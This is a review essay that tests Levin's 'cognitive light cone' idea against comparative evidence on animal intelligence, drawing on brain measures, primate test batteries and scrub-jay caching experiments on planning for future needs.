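# Planning horizons and scope of concern across animal species: does reach track intelligence?

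## What is being claimed, and what would count as evidence?

An animal's time horizon is the time between its behaviour and the outcomes that behaviour serves. Its scope of concern is the set of other individuals it will accept a loss or make an effort to help. Species differ greatly in both. Some eat food where they find it while others bury it for months, and some defend only their own young while others feed their neighbours' young. Biologists and psychologists have mostly studied time horizons in work on food storing, tool use, navigation and patience, and scope of concern separately, in work on kinship, insect colonies and cooperation.

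Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, and several co-authors have combined planning horizons and scope of concern in a single idea. They hold that we can compare minds of any kind by the size, in space and time, of the largest goals they can pursue, and that what an agent can care about is central to how intelligent it is. The idea is attractive because humans save for old age, send money to strangers and are also good at solving problems. Whether the pattern holds across other species depends a good deal on exactly what the idea claims.

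### The cognitive light cone

The term "cognitive light cone" comes from Levin (2019), *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*. In relativity, a light cone contains the events that a given point in space and time can influence or be influenced by. Levin's cognitive light cone is the region of space and time that contains the largest goals an agent can pursue. He draws it on a chart with time on the vertical axis and the three dimensions of space combined on the horizontal axis. The agent is at the center, in the present, and the boundary passes through the most distant events that the agent can measure and tries to regulate. Memory determines how far the region extends into the past, and anticipation how far it extends into the future.

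A tick has a tiny region on this chart because it senses and acts on what lies right beside it, with little memory or foresight. A dog remembers a great deal but looks ahead very little, and Levin thinks its mind probably cannot work with what will happen next month or in the next town. Humans can remember about a century back and anticipate decades ahead, and their goals sometimes cover the whole planet.

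*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022), which Levin co-authored, rebuilt the idea around "care". In its terms, an agent is under stress when its current state differs from its optimal one. Care is concern to relieve that stress, and intelligence is the degree to which an agent can identify and seek that relief. The cone encloses every state that the agent can be moved to spend energy changing. A bacterium manages the local sugar concentration, while humans pursue goals that outlast their own lives. A dog has a larger area of concern than a bacterium, but it probably couldn't care about an event 100 miles away and two months ahead. The paper also uses the framework to give advice on designing artificial intelligence.

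The guess about the dog is the closest either paper comes to a prediction about a particular species, and no experiment supports it. The 2019 paper puts the limit at several miles or two weeks in one passage and at the next town or next month in another. These limits are illustrations rather than measurements.

Care in this sense need not involve kindness. Doctor and colleagues discuss Māra, the demon of Buddhist scripture, whose wish to keep every being from awakening gives him a cone that covers all of space and time. They draw a separate "physical light cone" for the states an agent could reach, since an agent may care about things it cannot affect and be able to affect things it does not care about. The boundary of its care therefore does not follow from how well it senses or how fast it moves.

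### Three versions of the claim

If the claim is a definition, then reach is the measure of intelligence. Levin writes that the size and shape of the boundary "defines the sophistication of the agent", and Doctor and colleagues hold that all intelligences "can be compared directly" by the maximum scale of their goals. No comparison of species could show this to be false. Suppose an insect stores food for a season it will not live to see but fails every learning task. By the definition, it is more intelligent than a bird that learns quickly but seeks only its next meal. The failed tasks are not evidence against this ranking, because under the definition they do not measure intelligence.

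The leading example in the 2022 paper shows that, under its definition, a person's intelligence can go from finite to infinite without any improvement in their ability to solve problems. The example is the bodhisattva vow of Mahāyāna Buddhism, a commitment to attain awakening for the benefit of all sentient beings. On the chart, a person who takes the vow acquires an infinite region of care, and Doctor and colleagues conclude that "care translates into intelligence". They also grant that the person is unlikely to notice any such extension and that their mind will in many ways carry on as before.

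A definition can still be useful, and Levin accepts that a scientific metaphor should be judged by whether it improves prediction and control in new cases. By that test, reach is useful only if it predicts something other than itself, such as how well animals learn, innovate or cope with unfamiliar problems.

The clearest statement of this correlational version is in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, from February 2026. As a first approximation, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) write that "the more extended an agent's cognitive light cone, the greater its ability" to solve increasingly challenging problems flexibly. They define intelligence as pursuing a fixed goal by variable means, a formula they credit to the psychologist William James. An observer can look for that without asking how distant the goal is, so this version could turn out to be wrong, although researchers dispute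 how to measure intelligence across species.

Some of Pezzulo and Levin's wording makes their claim hard to refute. They describe the cone as a boundary on goals, memory, prediction and "problem-solving capacity", and they count the diversity of an agent's means among its dimensions. A cone defined to include problem solving will correlate with problem solving whatever animals do, so a fair test has to measure only distance in time, distance in space, and the number of other individuals an agent acts for. They also say that the dimensions need not vary together, and that a shrinking cone can be an intelligent response to changed circumstances. A honeybee, for example, may pursue goals over a wide area but only a short time. These qualifications are sensible biology, but they mean that the claim can only be tested as a tendency across many species, because no single exception could refute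 it.

Such a test needs a measure of intelligence that leaves reach out, and Levin has helped to build one. In 2025 Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, defined intelligence as search efficiency:

K = log₁₀(cost of a blind search ÷ cost of the agent's search)

The blind search is a random walk through the same set of possible states, under the same physical limits, until it reaches the goal. A K of 2 means that the agent gets there in a hundredth of the time the blind search takes. In the first example, an amoeba crawls 100 micrometres up a chemical gradient in about 100 seconds. Random wandering would take roughly 17,500 seconds, so K is slightly above 2. In the second, a flatworm is placed in water containing barium, which destroys its head, and it grows a barium-tolerant head within 37 days. A blind search through combinations of only ten of the genes involved would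 take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, so K is about 21.

In this scheme, the agent's horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead, is part of the description of the problem and does not enter the ratio. A longer horizon may help an agent find a more efficient route, but it does not raise the score by itself, and an agent with small, nearby goals can score as high as one with vast goals. In the two worked cases the horizon does rise with K, from about 1 step to about 22,000, but two cases are very few, and Chis-Ciure and Levin call their horizon estimates educated guesses. The flatworm's figure is the length of a six-hour phase in the division of its stem cells, counted in one-second steps, so it measures a delay in a tissue rather than foresight. K also depends on how one specifies the problem and the random walk, so it does not by itself rank species.

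The causal version says that widening care raises intelligence. According to Doctor and colleagues, an agent that makes relieving other beings' stress one of its main goals "necessarily increases" its cognitive boundary, and its intelligence grows along with it. They propose that sensors that once monitored only the agent's own condition begin to register the condition of others. The agent then has more to put right, and solving these harder problems requires more intelligence, which in turn lets the agent notice more distress. They think this loop runs both over evolution and within a single life. To support the claim that care is the cause, they compare the bodhisattva with someone who vows only to know everything. They argue that pure curiosity stalls because it includes no drive to change anything.

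Caring about more individuals necessarily enlarges a boundary drawn around what one cares about, but it necessarily enlarges intelligence only if intelligence is defined as that boundary. If intelligence is measured separately, the causal version needs evidence that lineages or individuals first came to act for more others and later became better at solving problems. A correlation alone would fit the reverse explanation equally well, in which a better brain lets an animal keep track of more companions and more distant events. It would also fit a common cause such as long life, which gives an animal time both to learn and to collect delayed rewards.

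### Represented and teleonomic goals

A young hibernator may hoard food in autumn for a winter it has never experienced. This example, from *The evolution of foresight* (Suddendorf and Corballis, 2007), has two possible explanations. The animal might have an internal model of the lean months and store food for them. The full larder would then be a represented goal, a future state that the agent models and can adjust its behaviour towards when conditions or values change. Alternatively, a cue such as shortening days might trigger hoarding because ancestors that hoarded at that cue left more descendants. The larder would then be a teleonomic goal, an outcome that behaviour reliably reaches because natural selection shaped it to do so, whether or not the animal has any idea of winter. The animal stores the same food for the same months under either explanation. Suddendorf and Corballis treat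 this hoarding as instinct, which works well as long as the seasons keep their pattern.

Biologists adopted the word "teleonomy" in the late 1950s to speak of purpose in organisms without implying that evolution has a plan. Okasha (2022) describes in *Goal Attributions in Biology* how the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr applied it to any process with an endpoint and an evolved program behind it, such as a salmon's return to its natal stream. Mayr kept the word "purposive" for behaviour that stems from a mental representation of the goal. Okasha doubts that all teleonomic processes belong in one category. An account of how a tadpole becomes a frog does not explain how a salamander regrows a limb or how a salmon finds its stream, and people are known to see intention where there is none. If that doubt is sound, a scale that ranks all agents by the size of their goals compares unlike things.

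Experimenters can often tell the two kinds of goal apart. In a test that Okasha takes from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes that food unattractive. The rat was pressing to get the food if it now stops, and from habit if it continues. Experimenters can test for long horizons in the same way, by changing the future that the behaviour serves and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. Behaviour that merely looks planned is weak evidence. The hunting spider *Portia* scans the ground and then takes a long detour, losing sight of its prey on the way, as if it had planned the route, but experiments traced this behaviour to a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of view.

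Doctor and colleagues say that goal-directedness doesn't require represented goals, only "a cybernetic kind of teleonomic functionality", the sort of self-correction a thermostat has. Much more than planning meets this standard. Hibernating animals and salmon meet it, and so do tissues. Levin observes that the cells of a human body carry out repairs that maintain it for up to a hundred years, well beyond the life of many of the cells. By that standard, a patch of human skin has about the same time horizon as the whole person. A pregnant dog's body works towards a litter for about nine weeks, which is already longer than the two months that the dog supposedly cannot care about. Migration and the years that cicadas spend underground raise the same difficulty on a larger scale.

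The definition includes teleonomic goals, which an animal's behavior can serve without the animal representing them. But the ranking of tick, dog and human is based on memory and anticipation, and so on goals each animal can keep in mind. Whether reach tracks intelligence may well depend on which kind of goal is meant.

The line between them does not match the line between creatures with brains and those without. Chis-Ciure and Levin point to flatworms whose tissue voltages experimenters have altered with a drug. The worms look normal and keep a single head, but when they are cut, the fragments grow two heads. The voltage pattern seems to store the layout of a body that does not yet exist, and experimenters can rewrite it. This is some kind of representation, but it concerns anatomy, and there is no sign that it models a distant event.

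### Mental time travel

Mental time travel, the most demanding way of representing the future, means remembering past events as experienced and imagining oneself in future ones. Suddendorf and Corballis coined the term in 1997. They ranked it above two simpler ways of dealing with the future. An animal can learn that a sound predicts food and salivate when it hears the sound. It can also have general knowledge about the future, as a person knows that the sun will set without picturing a particular evening. Mental time travel involves imagining a particular occasion, such as a dinner party with its guests, seating and menu. Remembering past events and imagining future ones seem to share mechanisms, since some patients with amnesia can say neither what happened yesterday nor what might happen tomorrow. On this view, memory for episodes is adaptive because it supplies material for imagining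 the future.

Animals cannot describe what they imagine, so Suddendorf and Corballis proposed a behavioural standard for mental time travel. The action must be voluntary and must solve a problem that the animal does not yet face, which rules out acting on a present hunger. The experimenter must also exclude chance, instinct, learned association and general knowledge as explanations. In 2007 they judged that no study of another species had convincingly met this standard. Endel Tulving, the psychologist who introduced the concept of episodic memory, had declared mental time travel uniquely human from the start. *A short natural history of mental time travels*, published in 2024, finds that his definition was more useful for research on people than for research on cognitive evolution.

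Collaro, Barton and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring episodic memory and mental time travel*, object that researchers hold animals to a test they often do not apply to people. They describe an experiment in which volunteers saw two successive arrangements of objects on a plain background and later had to say which arrangement a given object and position belonged to. Volunteers did better than chance even when they knew the answer without recalling anything of the original experience, perhaps because a fainter memory suggests an earlier event. Passing a behavioural test therefore does not prove mental time travel. But an animal that lacks mental time travel is not necessarily acting on instinct alone. It could know that food runs short in winter and act flexibly on that knowledge without imagining itself hungry.

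### Reach in time and reach across individuals

The light cone also combines time horizon and scope of concern, which can vary independently. A hibernator that fills its own larder acts months ahead, but only for itself. The piping plover, a shorebird that Okasha discusses, feigns a broken wing to lead predators away from its chicks. Its time horizon is minutes, but its scope of concern includes the brood. Pezzulo and Levin list an agent's "radius of care" as a separate dimension, whereas the argument of the 2022 paper conflates the two. Registering a companion's distress widens an animal's scope of concern but has no obvious effect on its time horizon, since it can relieve the companion without considering the future.

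Scope of concern raises the same question about representation. Worker honeybees eat other workers' eggs, so the colony rears the queen's offspring instead. Describing the worker as wanting the queen's young to thrive captures why the behaviour evolved. But Okasha rejects this description as an account of what goes on in the bee, because the bee's nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid.

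### Four patterns to look for

Simple agents with long reach would be the most direct evidence against the correlational claim. If animals with small brains and rigid habits regularly act in ways that serve outcomes months or years away, or labour for thousands of others, then reach as the 2022 paper defines it is a poor guide to problem solving. A defender can respond by counting only goals that the animal itself represents. This narrower claim is more plausible but less surprising, because modelling a distant future is itself a cognitive feat, which builds in some link with intelligence.

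Species that solve new problems in several domains, yet act only for the next few minutes or only for themselves, would also count against the claim that reach tracks intelligence. Such cases are harder to establish because an animal may fail a test of foresight that suits its habits badly. Repeated failures show a short horizon only when the same animals succeed at comparable tasks without a delay.

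Comparisons within a species avoid some of these problems, because the individuals have similar bodies, senses and ways of life. They are most relevant to the causal claim. Doctor and colleagues say that widening concern raises intelligence within a lifetime as well as over evolution. If so, people who care about more others, or who come to do so, should be better at solving problems. These comparisons are a weaker test of the correlational claim, because a trend across species can exist without a matching trend within a species.

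Finally, if a single quantity underlies the cone, time horizon and scope of concern should rise together, and species that act far in advance should also tend to act on behalf of many others. If the two varied independently, the size of a cone would combine unrelated traits. Intelligence might still be related to only one of them, and each would need its own explanation.

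## Can species be ranked by general intelligence?

Comparing reach with intelligence requires a way to score intelligence. Most psychologists accept one for people. Someone who does well on one kind of mental test tends to do well on others, and a single number called g, for general intelligence, can summarise the overlap. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reports that g typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in people's test performance. Nobody can give those tests to a lemur, a crow and an octopus, so researchers comparing species have measured brains, counted reports of clever behaviour, or set animals small puzzles.

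### Brain size and neuron counts

Brain size is easy to measure, and it contains no information about planning or helping. But elephants and whales have much larger brains than people. Dividing by body mass doesn't solve the problem: by the figures in BuzzFeed News' *Does (Brain) Size Matter?* (2015), a marmoset's brain is about 2.7% of its body mass and a human's about 2%. Harry Jerison of the University of California, Los Angeles, therefore devised the encephalization quotient (EQ), which compares an animal's brain with the brain one would expect in a mammal of its size:

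EQ = brain mass ÷ (c × body massᵇ)

The constants c and b come from a line fitted to many species. Humans score about seven, meaning their brains are about seven times the expected size. But a higher quotient does not always mean greater cognitive ability. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System* points out that capuchin monkeys have a higher quotient than gorillas, even though gorillas have greater cognitive ability.

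Rankings that correct brain size for body size depend heavily on b, the exponent relating expected brain mass to body mass. If b is two-thirds, close to the value Jerison used for the encephalization quotient (EQ), doubling an animal's body mass raises its expected brain mass by 59%. *A farewell to EQ* assumes that the two sexes are equally intelligent and estimates b from primates whose males are much bigger than their females. Its estimate is about 0.27, so doubling body mass raises expected brain mass by only 21%, and a gorilla's large body lowers its score less than under EQ. The new correction fits the results of cognitive tests better than EQ does.

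Body size alone accounts for more than 90% of the variation in brain size among primates, according to *Whatever you want*, so relative brain size, which corrects for body size, depends on the small remainder. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, adds that the slope of the line relating brain size to body size differs between orders of mammals and between families within an order. A single line fitted to several such groups can be too shallow or even slope the wrong way. Body size can also vary by up to 50% between populations of one species, which changes their relative brain size for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

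Neuron counts should be a better measure than brain size, since a gram of brain holds very different numbers of neurons in different animals. Pika, Sima and colleagues review the counts in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020). Primates have more neurons than other mammals with brains of the same size, and humans have about 86 billion. Parrots and passerines, the order that includes crows, have about twice as many as primates with brains of the same size. In the pallium, the part of a bird's brain that performs many of the functions of a mammal's cortex, neurons are packed more densely than in primates.

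Birds' densely packed neurons explain why ranking species by brain mass places birds too low, but they don't put birds level with apes. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400, so doubling the density of neurons would not come close to making up the difference. The location of the neurons also matters. An African elephant has about three times as many as a human, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. An octopus has roughly 500 million, most of them in its arms. Its ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, and it has no cortex or pallium to compare. Octopuses learn well in captivity, mostly live alone, and often die within a year or two. They could be an important exception to the claim that reach tracks intelligence, if anyone could place them on the same scale as vertebrates.

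### A general factor across primates

According to Burkart and colleagues, Robert Deaner and colleagues pooled laboratory results from 24 groups of primates on nine kinds of task. In one of these, reversal learning, an animal learns which of two objects earns food and must then switch when the experimenter reverses the rule. A model that gave each group a single overall ability correctly predicted 85% of the rankings, and the great apes ranked highest.

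In 2007 Deaner's team compared these abilities with brain measures and found that absolute brain size predicted them better than EQ. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* remarks that this finding was so counterintuitive that the team put it in their paper's title. Deaner told Grand Valley State University, where he worked, that controlling completely for body size was "almost certainly a mistake", but he still thought some correction was probably necessary. Men generally have larger brains than women without any consistent difference in IQ, and elephants and whales do not seem to be smarter than people. His team had too few species to settle the matter.

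In *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) took their evidence mostly from outside the laboratory. They searched more than 4,000 articles, published over 75 years, for reports of primates inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools or extracting hidden food, and added cases of deception from an existing list. Because well-studied species produce more reports, the researchers corrected each count for the amount of research on the species. Across 62 species, the ten pairwise correlations between the five behaviours ranged from 0.51 to 0.74, and a single factor explained 65% of the variation.

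Related species may share a trait because they inherited it from a common ancestor, so they are not independent evidence. When Reader and colleagues corrected for shared ancestry, one factor still explained 53% of the variance. High scores seem to have evolved separately in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes. The scores also agreed moderately with Deaner's laboratory ranking (r² = 0.36, or 0.23 after the correction for ancestry), so two very different methods give partly the same order.

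Observers may be more likely to describe an ape's behaviour as clever than another primate's. Reader and colleagues repeated the analysis without the great apes and got an equivalent result, which partly addresses this concern. But the records are still very uneven. According to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchins account for 96% of recorded cases of primate tool use. The scores are probably reliable enough to separate an ape from a typical lemur, but much less reliable for comparing two little-studied monkeys.

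Group size was unrelated to this general score but correlated with brain size, which is a reason for caution about using brain size in any study of scope of concern. If large-brained species turned out to help more companions, the link might come from living in larger groups and have little to do with problem-solving ability.

### General intelligence within a species

Researchers also ask whether some individuals of a species do better than others across many kinds of task. Burkart and colleagues find the best evidence for this in mice, where one factor usually explains 30% to 40% of the variation in performance on learning tasks. Mice with high scores also do better on tests of working memory and reasoning, and the factor does not seem to be a by-product of fear or physical fitness. The results from chimpanzees conflict. One analysis of 106 animals found no general factor, while a study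 of 99 others, using much the same tasks, found one and estimated its heritability at about 53%.

Poirier (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, reports much weaker support, with an average of only 0.185 across 555 correlations between cognitive measures. This conflicts with the mouse results less than it seems to, because weak correlations can still produce a main factor of respectable size. If five tasks all correlate with one another at 0.185, the main factor accounts for 35% of the variation, compared with 20% if the tasks are unrelated. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* raises the further difficulty that several tasks may correlate because they all draw on associative learning, the linking of a cue with a reward.

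Even firm evidence of a general intelligence factor within species would not let us rank one species against another, because the factor on which individual mice differ might not be the same as the one on which individual macaques differ.

### Equal intellects or separate skills

The psychologist Euan Macphail thought no ranking was justified. In 1985 he concluded that there were "no differences, either qualitative or quantitative, among vertebrates" other than humans. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021) summarises this view. Macphail held that animals solve problems mainly by forming associations, and that humans differ because they have language. He argued that when one species outperforms another, the cause may be a "contextual variable" such as eyesight, dexterity or hunger. For example, a fish that fails to learn which colour hides food may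 simply see the colours poorly.

Most of the published replies to Macphail's hypothesis were hostile, and one called it "the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition". However, *Macphail (1987) Revisited* finds it less implausible than it first appears and suggests that it may be impossible to refute, since nobody can be sure that a test suits every species equally well. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue from research on birds that intelligence does vary between species and that some of it goes beyond associative learning.

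The best evidence against Macphail's claim that nonhuman vertebrates are equally intelligent comes from differences in which tasks each species finds easier. Monkeys learn to sort pictures faster when a single feature decides the category than when no single feature does. *Arthropod Intelligence?* notes that pigeons do not share this advantage. Poor eyesight or a lack of hunger should slow a pigeon on both kinds of sorting, so neither easily explains the result. The result shows that the two animals learn differently, but one such difference is not enough to rank them. If Macphail was right, reach does not track intelligence among nonhuman vertebrates, because their time horizons vary despite their equal intelligence.

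Other researchers accept that species differ but deny that they differ along one scale. On this view, natural selection builds separate skills for separate problems, so a food-storing bird can have an excellent memory for places without being better at anything else. Such skills can be rigid. For example, a digging wasp interrupted while measuring a hole for its larva starts the whole sequence again.

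Scores on different skills correlate across primates, which is evidence against the skills having evolved entirely independently. But Reader and colleagues acknowledge that several separate skills could have evolved together and produced the same correlations. Their data also leave out spatial memory, the skill that matters most for finding stored food. Burkart and colleagues favour a mixture of general ability and specialised skills, and that seems to fit the evidence best.

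### One battery, different rankings

Esther Herrmann and colleagues introduced the Primate Cognition Test Battery in 2007 to test many skills in the same way. Its 16 tasks cover physical problems, such as tracking food under moving cups or choosing the larger of two amounts, and social ones, such as following a gaze or copying a solution. The team tested 106 chimpanzees with an average age of about ten, 32 orangutans, and 105 children aged about two and a half. The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, and both did better than the orangutans. On the social tasks, the children did much better than both ape species. A single average would have hidden this pattern. Because of the age difference, the equal scores on the physical tasks are also little evidence of how adult humans and chimpanzees compare.

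Pika and colleagues adapted the battery for eight hand-raised ravens, which answered by pointing or pecking with their beaks. The birds matched the apes at judging quantities and in the tasks labelled theory of mind, did slightly worse on cause and communication, and did clearly worse on space. They performed as well at four months old as at sixteen. With only eight birds, the lack of a clear difference is weak evidence that none exists. The poor spatial scores are odd for a species that hides food and finds it again, and Pika and colleagues suggest that the ravens may have seen the experimenter as a competitor for the food.

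Four species of parrot, including the African grey, performed at chance on all the main parts of the same battery. Parrots have done well on other tests, so few researchers would conclude that they are far less intelligent than ravens. The two people who tested the ravens had raised them by hand, but the parrots' testers had not raised their birds. Macaques and baboons did about as well as apes on most of the tasks. Taken at face value, the results place monkeys and four-month-old ravens close to adult apes, and parrots far below them all.

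Results can differ within a species too. Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023), in *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*, tested 43 apes at Leipzig Zoo every two weeks for a year and a half. Differences between individuals were largely stable, but the two groups of chimpanzees also differed. A species' score may therefore depend on which group researchers test.

### When the score already includes foresight

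Reader and colleagues start from a standard definition of human intelligence that includes the ability to "reason, plan, solve problems", as do Burkart and colleagues. The *NSF Workshop Report*, published in 2025 after a meeting backed by the US National Science Foundation, defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments and then praises macaques for their planning. These uses of the word are reasonable, but if planning for the future raises an animal's score, a correlation between the score and the animal's time horizon is partly guaranteed.

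The study of apes in Leipzig shows how this can happen. In its first phase, only one pair of tasks had a substantial correlation. For the second phase, Bohn and colleagues added a task in which an ape could take one food pellet at once or wait 20 seconds for two. Five pairs then had substantial correlations, partly because of the new task. A general score built from that second set of tasks would have included patience. The effect can be large. If a score is the average of five unrelated tasks, each task will still correlate with the score at 1/√5, or about 0.45, because the task makes up a fifth of the score.

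The same problem arises in another way when Burkart and colleagues interpret Deaner's ranking as general intelligence. They support this interpretation by showing that the ranking correlates with self-control across primates, using data from MacLean and colleagues (2014). The two datasets are separate, so the correlation is a real finding. But if it is part of the reason for calling the ranking intelligence, it is not also fresh evidence that intelligent species exercise more self-control. Two of Deaner's nine tasks also come close to testing self-control or memory over a delay. One requires a detour to reach a reward, and the other makes the animal wait before it chooses a hiding place.

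### Which measures to use

For primates, the scores from Reader and colleagues are the best starting point, because none of their five behaviours requires an animal to wait for a reward or to benefit anyone else. Large differences in these scores deserve moderate confidence, and small ones deserve little. Deaner's ranking is a useful check, though the detour and delay tasks are best left out when the question is about patience. Absolute brain size is a rougher substitute, but it allows comparisons of many more species and is most reliable among close relatives.

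Neuron counts are a good reason not to dismiss birds for having small brains, but they cannot yet be used to tell whether a crow is more intelligent than a monkey. For species that distantly related, success on particular tasks is more informative than any overall score. No general ranking that includes insects or cephalopods deserves much confidence. Among measures of intelligence within a species, human g is by far the best established, and it allows the most direct test of whether more intelligent individuals plan further ahead or care about more others.

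## Do food-storing animals plan for a future need?

*The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays* (Clayton, Emery and Dickinson, 2006) reports that a Clark's nutcracker, a mountain-dwelling relative of the crow, may hide seeds in October and recover them up to nine months later. Nutcrackers and jays use thousands of hiding places. *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023) puts a bird's chance of recovering one of its own caches at between 50% and 99%. A black-capped chickadee can hide hundreds of seeds in a day, mostly to eat within days or weeks, while a grey squirrel may bury several thousand nuts in autumn and dig them up through the winter.

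Some species could hardly survive without storing food. The Canada jay lives in northern forests, hides food under bark and lichen from late summer, and begins to breed before the snow has gone. *Fecal DNA metabarcoding helps characterize the Canada jay's diet* identified the food in the birds' stomachs and droppings, and estimated that 39% of the items adults ate in winter came from stores and only 6% were fresh. *Autumn freeze-thaw events carry over to depress late-winter reproductive performance* found that the jays raise fewer young in spring after autumns when the temperature often crosses freezing, presumably because their stores spoil.

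None of this shows that the jay is thinking about spring. Clayton and colleagues point out that western scrub-jays with no suitable food to hide will hide stones. The urge to cache also depends on the bird's current appetite. After eating powdered peanuts, which it cannot hide, a scrub-jay caches less food in general and fewer peanuts in particular. A bird storing food for winter would have no reason to store fewer peanuts because it had just eaten some. So a full store of food looks like a teleonomic goal, at least in part. The experiments test whether, in addition to this urge, a bird can adjust what it hides, and where, to a future need that it represents.

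### Remembering what, where and when

A bird has to remember what happened to it before it can plan from experience. *Episodic memory in animals?* (Zentall, 2025) describes a 1998 experiment in which Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson tested this kind of memory in scrub-jays. The jays first learned that wax worms, their favourite food, rot with time while peanuts keep. They then hid worms in one side of a tray and peanuts in the other. Jays that got the tray back after 4 hours searched the worm side more than jays that got it back after 124 hours. The jays had remembered what they hid, where, and how long ago.

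Psychologists call this episodic-like memory. The term covers the behavioural features of episodic memory and leaves open whether the animal relives the event. In scrub-jays this memory is also flexible, because the birds can combine it with information they learn later. Brea and colleagues describe an experiment in which jays hid peanuts and crickets in a different tray on each of three days. The jays searched the first two trays, each three days after filling it, and found that the crickets had decayed, although in earlier trials crickets had still been fresh after three days. When the third tray was returned, the birds searched less for its crickets than for its peanuts.

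Zentall objects that an animal can know what, where and when without remembering the event, just as he knows that the Declaration of Independence was signed in Philadelphia in 1776. A jay might likewise keep and update a list of facts about its stores. Zentall prefers to ask an animal an unexpected question about something it had no reason to memorise. *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory through the incidental encoding* reports that jays can answer such a question. Pigeons, which don't store food, can too. Zentall's pigeons learned to peck a red light if they had just eaten and a green light if they had not. When these lights appeared without warning during a different task, the birds chose correctly about 66% of the time, and over 80% when that task's outcome had been surprising.

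Success on these tests does not closely follow any ranking of species by general intelligence. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (Davies and Clayton, 2024) lists rats, dogs, cats and dolphins among the animals that recall incidental details, and cuttlefish can indicate whether they saw or smelled a food. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task* found no such memory in the chimpanzees it tested, though apes have passed a similar test elsewhere. People also fail some of the tasks, so a failure may be due to the procedure as much as to memory.

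Jays also use memory to predict what they will find when they search. In another experiment from Clayton's laboratory, jays hid peanuts in one half of each of two trays and dog kibble in the other half. They then recovered the peanuts from the first tray and the kibble from the second. The experimenters fed them powdered kibble until they no longer wanted it, then let them search both trays. If the birds had merely associated trays with foods, they would have gone to the first tray, where they had both hidden and found peanuts. Instead they searched mostly in the second, where the peanuts still were, so they were acting on a represented goal, though one only seconds ahead.

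### Acting against a present appetite

According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans can act for a need they do not feel at the time. On this view, an animal that has eaten its fill cannot prepare for being hungry tomorrow. Hoarding by well-fed birds does not refute the hypothesis, because the urge to hoard may itself be a need the birds feel at the time.

To test the hypothesis, an experimenter has to make an animal's present wants differ from its future ones. One way is to use specific satiety, in which an animal that has eaten plenty of one food loses interest in that food but not in others. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* (Thom and Clayton, 2014) describes a 2007 experiment by Sérgio Correia, Dickinson and Clayton that used this effect. For example, a scrub-jay that had just filled up on peanuts could hide both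 peanuts and kibble, but it would be filled up on kibble before it got its caches back, and would then want peanuts. On the first trial the birds hid less of the food they were tired of, in line with their present appetite. On the second and third trials they switched to hiding the food they would want when they recovered their caches three and a half hours later.

Lucy Cheke and Clayton extended the method to Eurasian jays in 2012. The jays recovered their caches on two occasions, with a different appetite each time, and had stored the appropriate food for each. Thom and Clayton note that the jays may have learned which food to put in which tray without understanding that one occasion came after the other.

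The weak point in Correia's experiment is that the jays' caching changed after the first trial. By the second trial they had already recovered their caches once and may have repeated whatever had turned out well. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* reports that Suddendorf and Corballis go further and deny that the birds preferred to store the food that would become more desirable.

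Results from other species are mixed. Davies and Clayton report that rats and rhesus macaques appear to fail to plan for a future need when it conflicts with a present one, while squirrel monkeys succeed. If that difference is real, it weakens the idea that foresight increases with general intelligence, because macaques are among the monkeys that score highest for innovation, tool use and social learning.

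### Planning for breakfast

The best-known evidence for planning in a food-storing animal is a 2007 experiment by Caroline Raby, Clayton, Dickinson and another colleague, which gave scrub-jays no chance to learn from earlier caching. Eight birds spent three mornings in each of two rooms. One room had breakfast, ground to a powder so that they could not hide it, and the other had no food for the first two hours. For the rest of each day they could eat freely. On the sixth evening, for the first and only time, the experimenters gave them food they could hide and let them into both rooms.

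*Time in mind* (Pendleton and Clayton, 2026) reports that the jays hid an average of 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other (p = 0.02). In a second experiment, the birds were given a different food in each room in the mornings, and they preferred to hide in each room the food it usually lacked. Both patterns would have given them a better breakfast the next day.

The jays had never hidden or recovered food in these rooms during the experiment, so they could not have been repeating an action that had been rewarded there. Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) agree in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* that this rules out the objection to the satiety experiments. Other explanations that don't involve planning remain possible.

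### Explanations without planning

One alternative is long-delay learning, which Amodio and colleagues call the mnemonic association hypothesis. When a jay digs up a cache, it remembers hiding the food there. If the food is good, the memory strengthens the jay's tendency to hide that food in that place, even if it hid the food hours or days earlier. The jay learns only at recovery and never has to think ahead. This could explain the satiety experiments and why jays stop using a tray when their food keeps disappearing from it.

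The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested that the breakfast result may reflect a built-in tendency in jays to store a food where they have not found it before. A jay with this tendency would favour the room without breakfast whether or not it expected to wake up there hungry. The tendency would also spread the bird's supplies more evenly, so a thief that raided one spot, or took only one kind of food, would do less damage. Field observations offer some support. Observers of American crows at walnut trees never saw them hide nuts near the trees, and the birds carried nuts up to two kilometres away.

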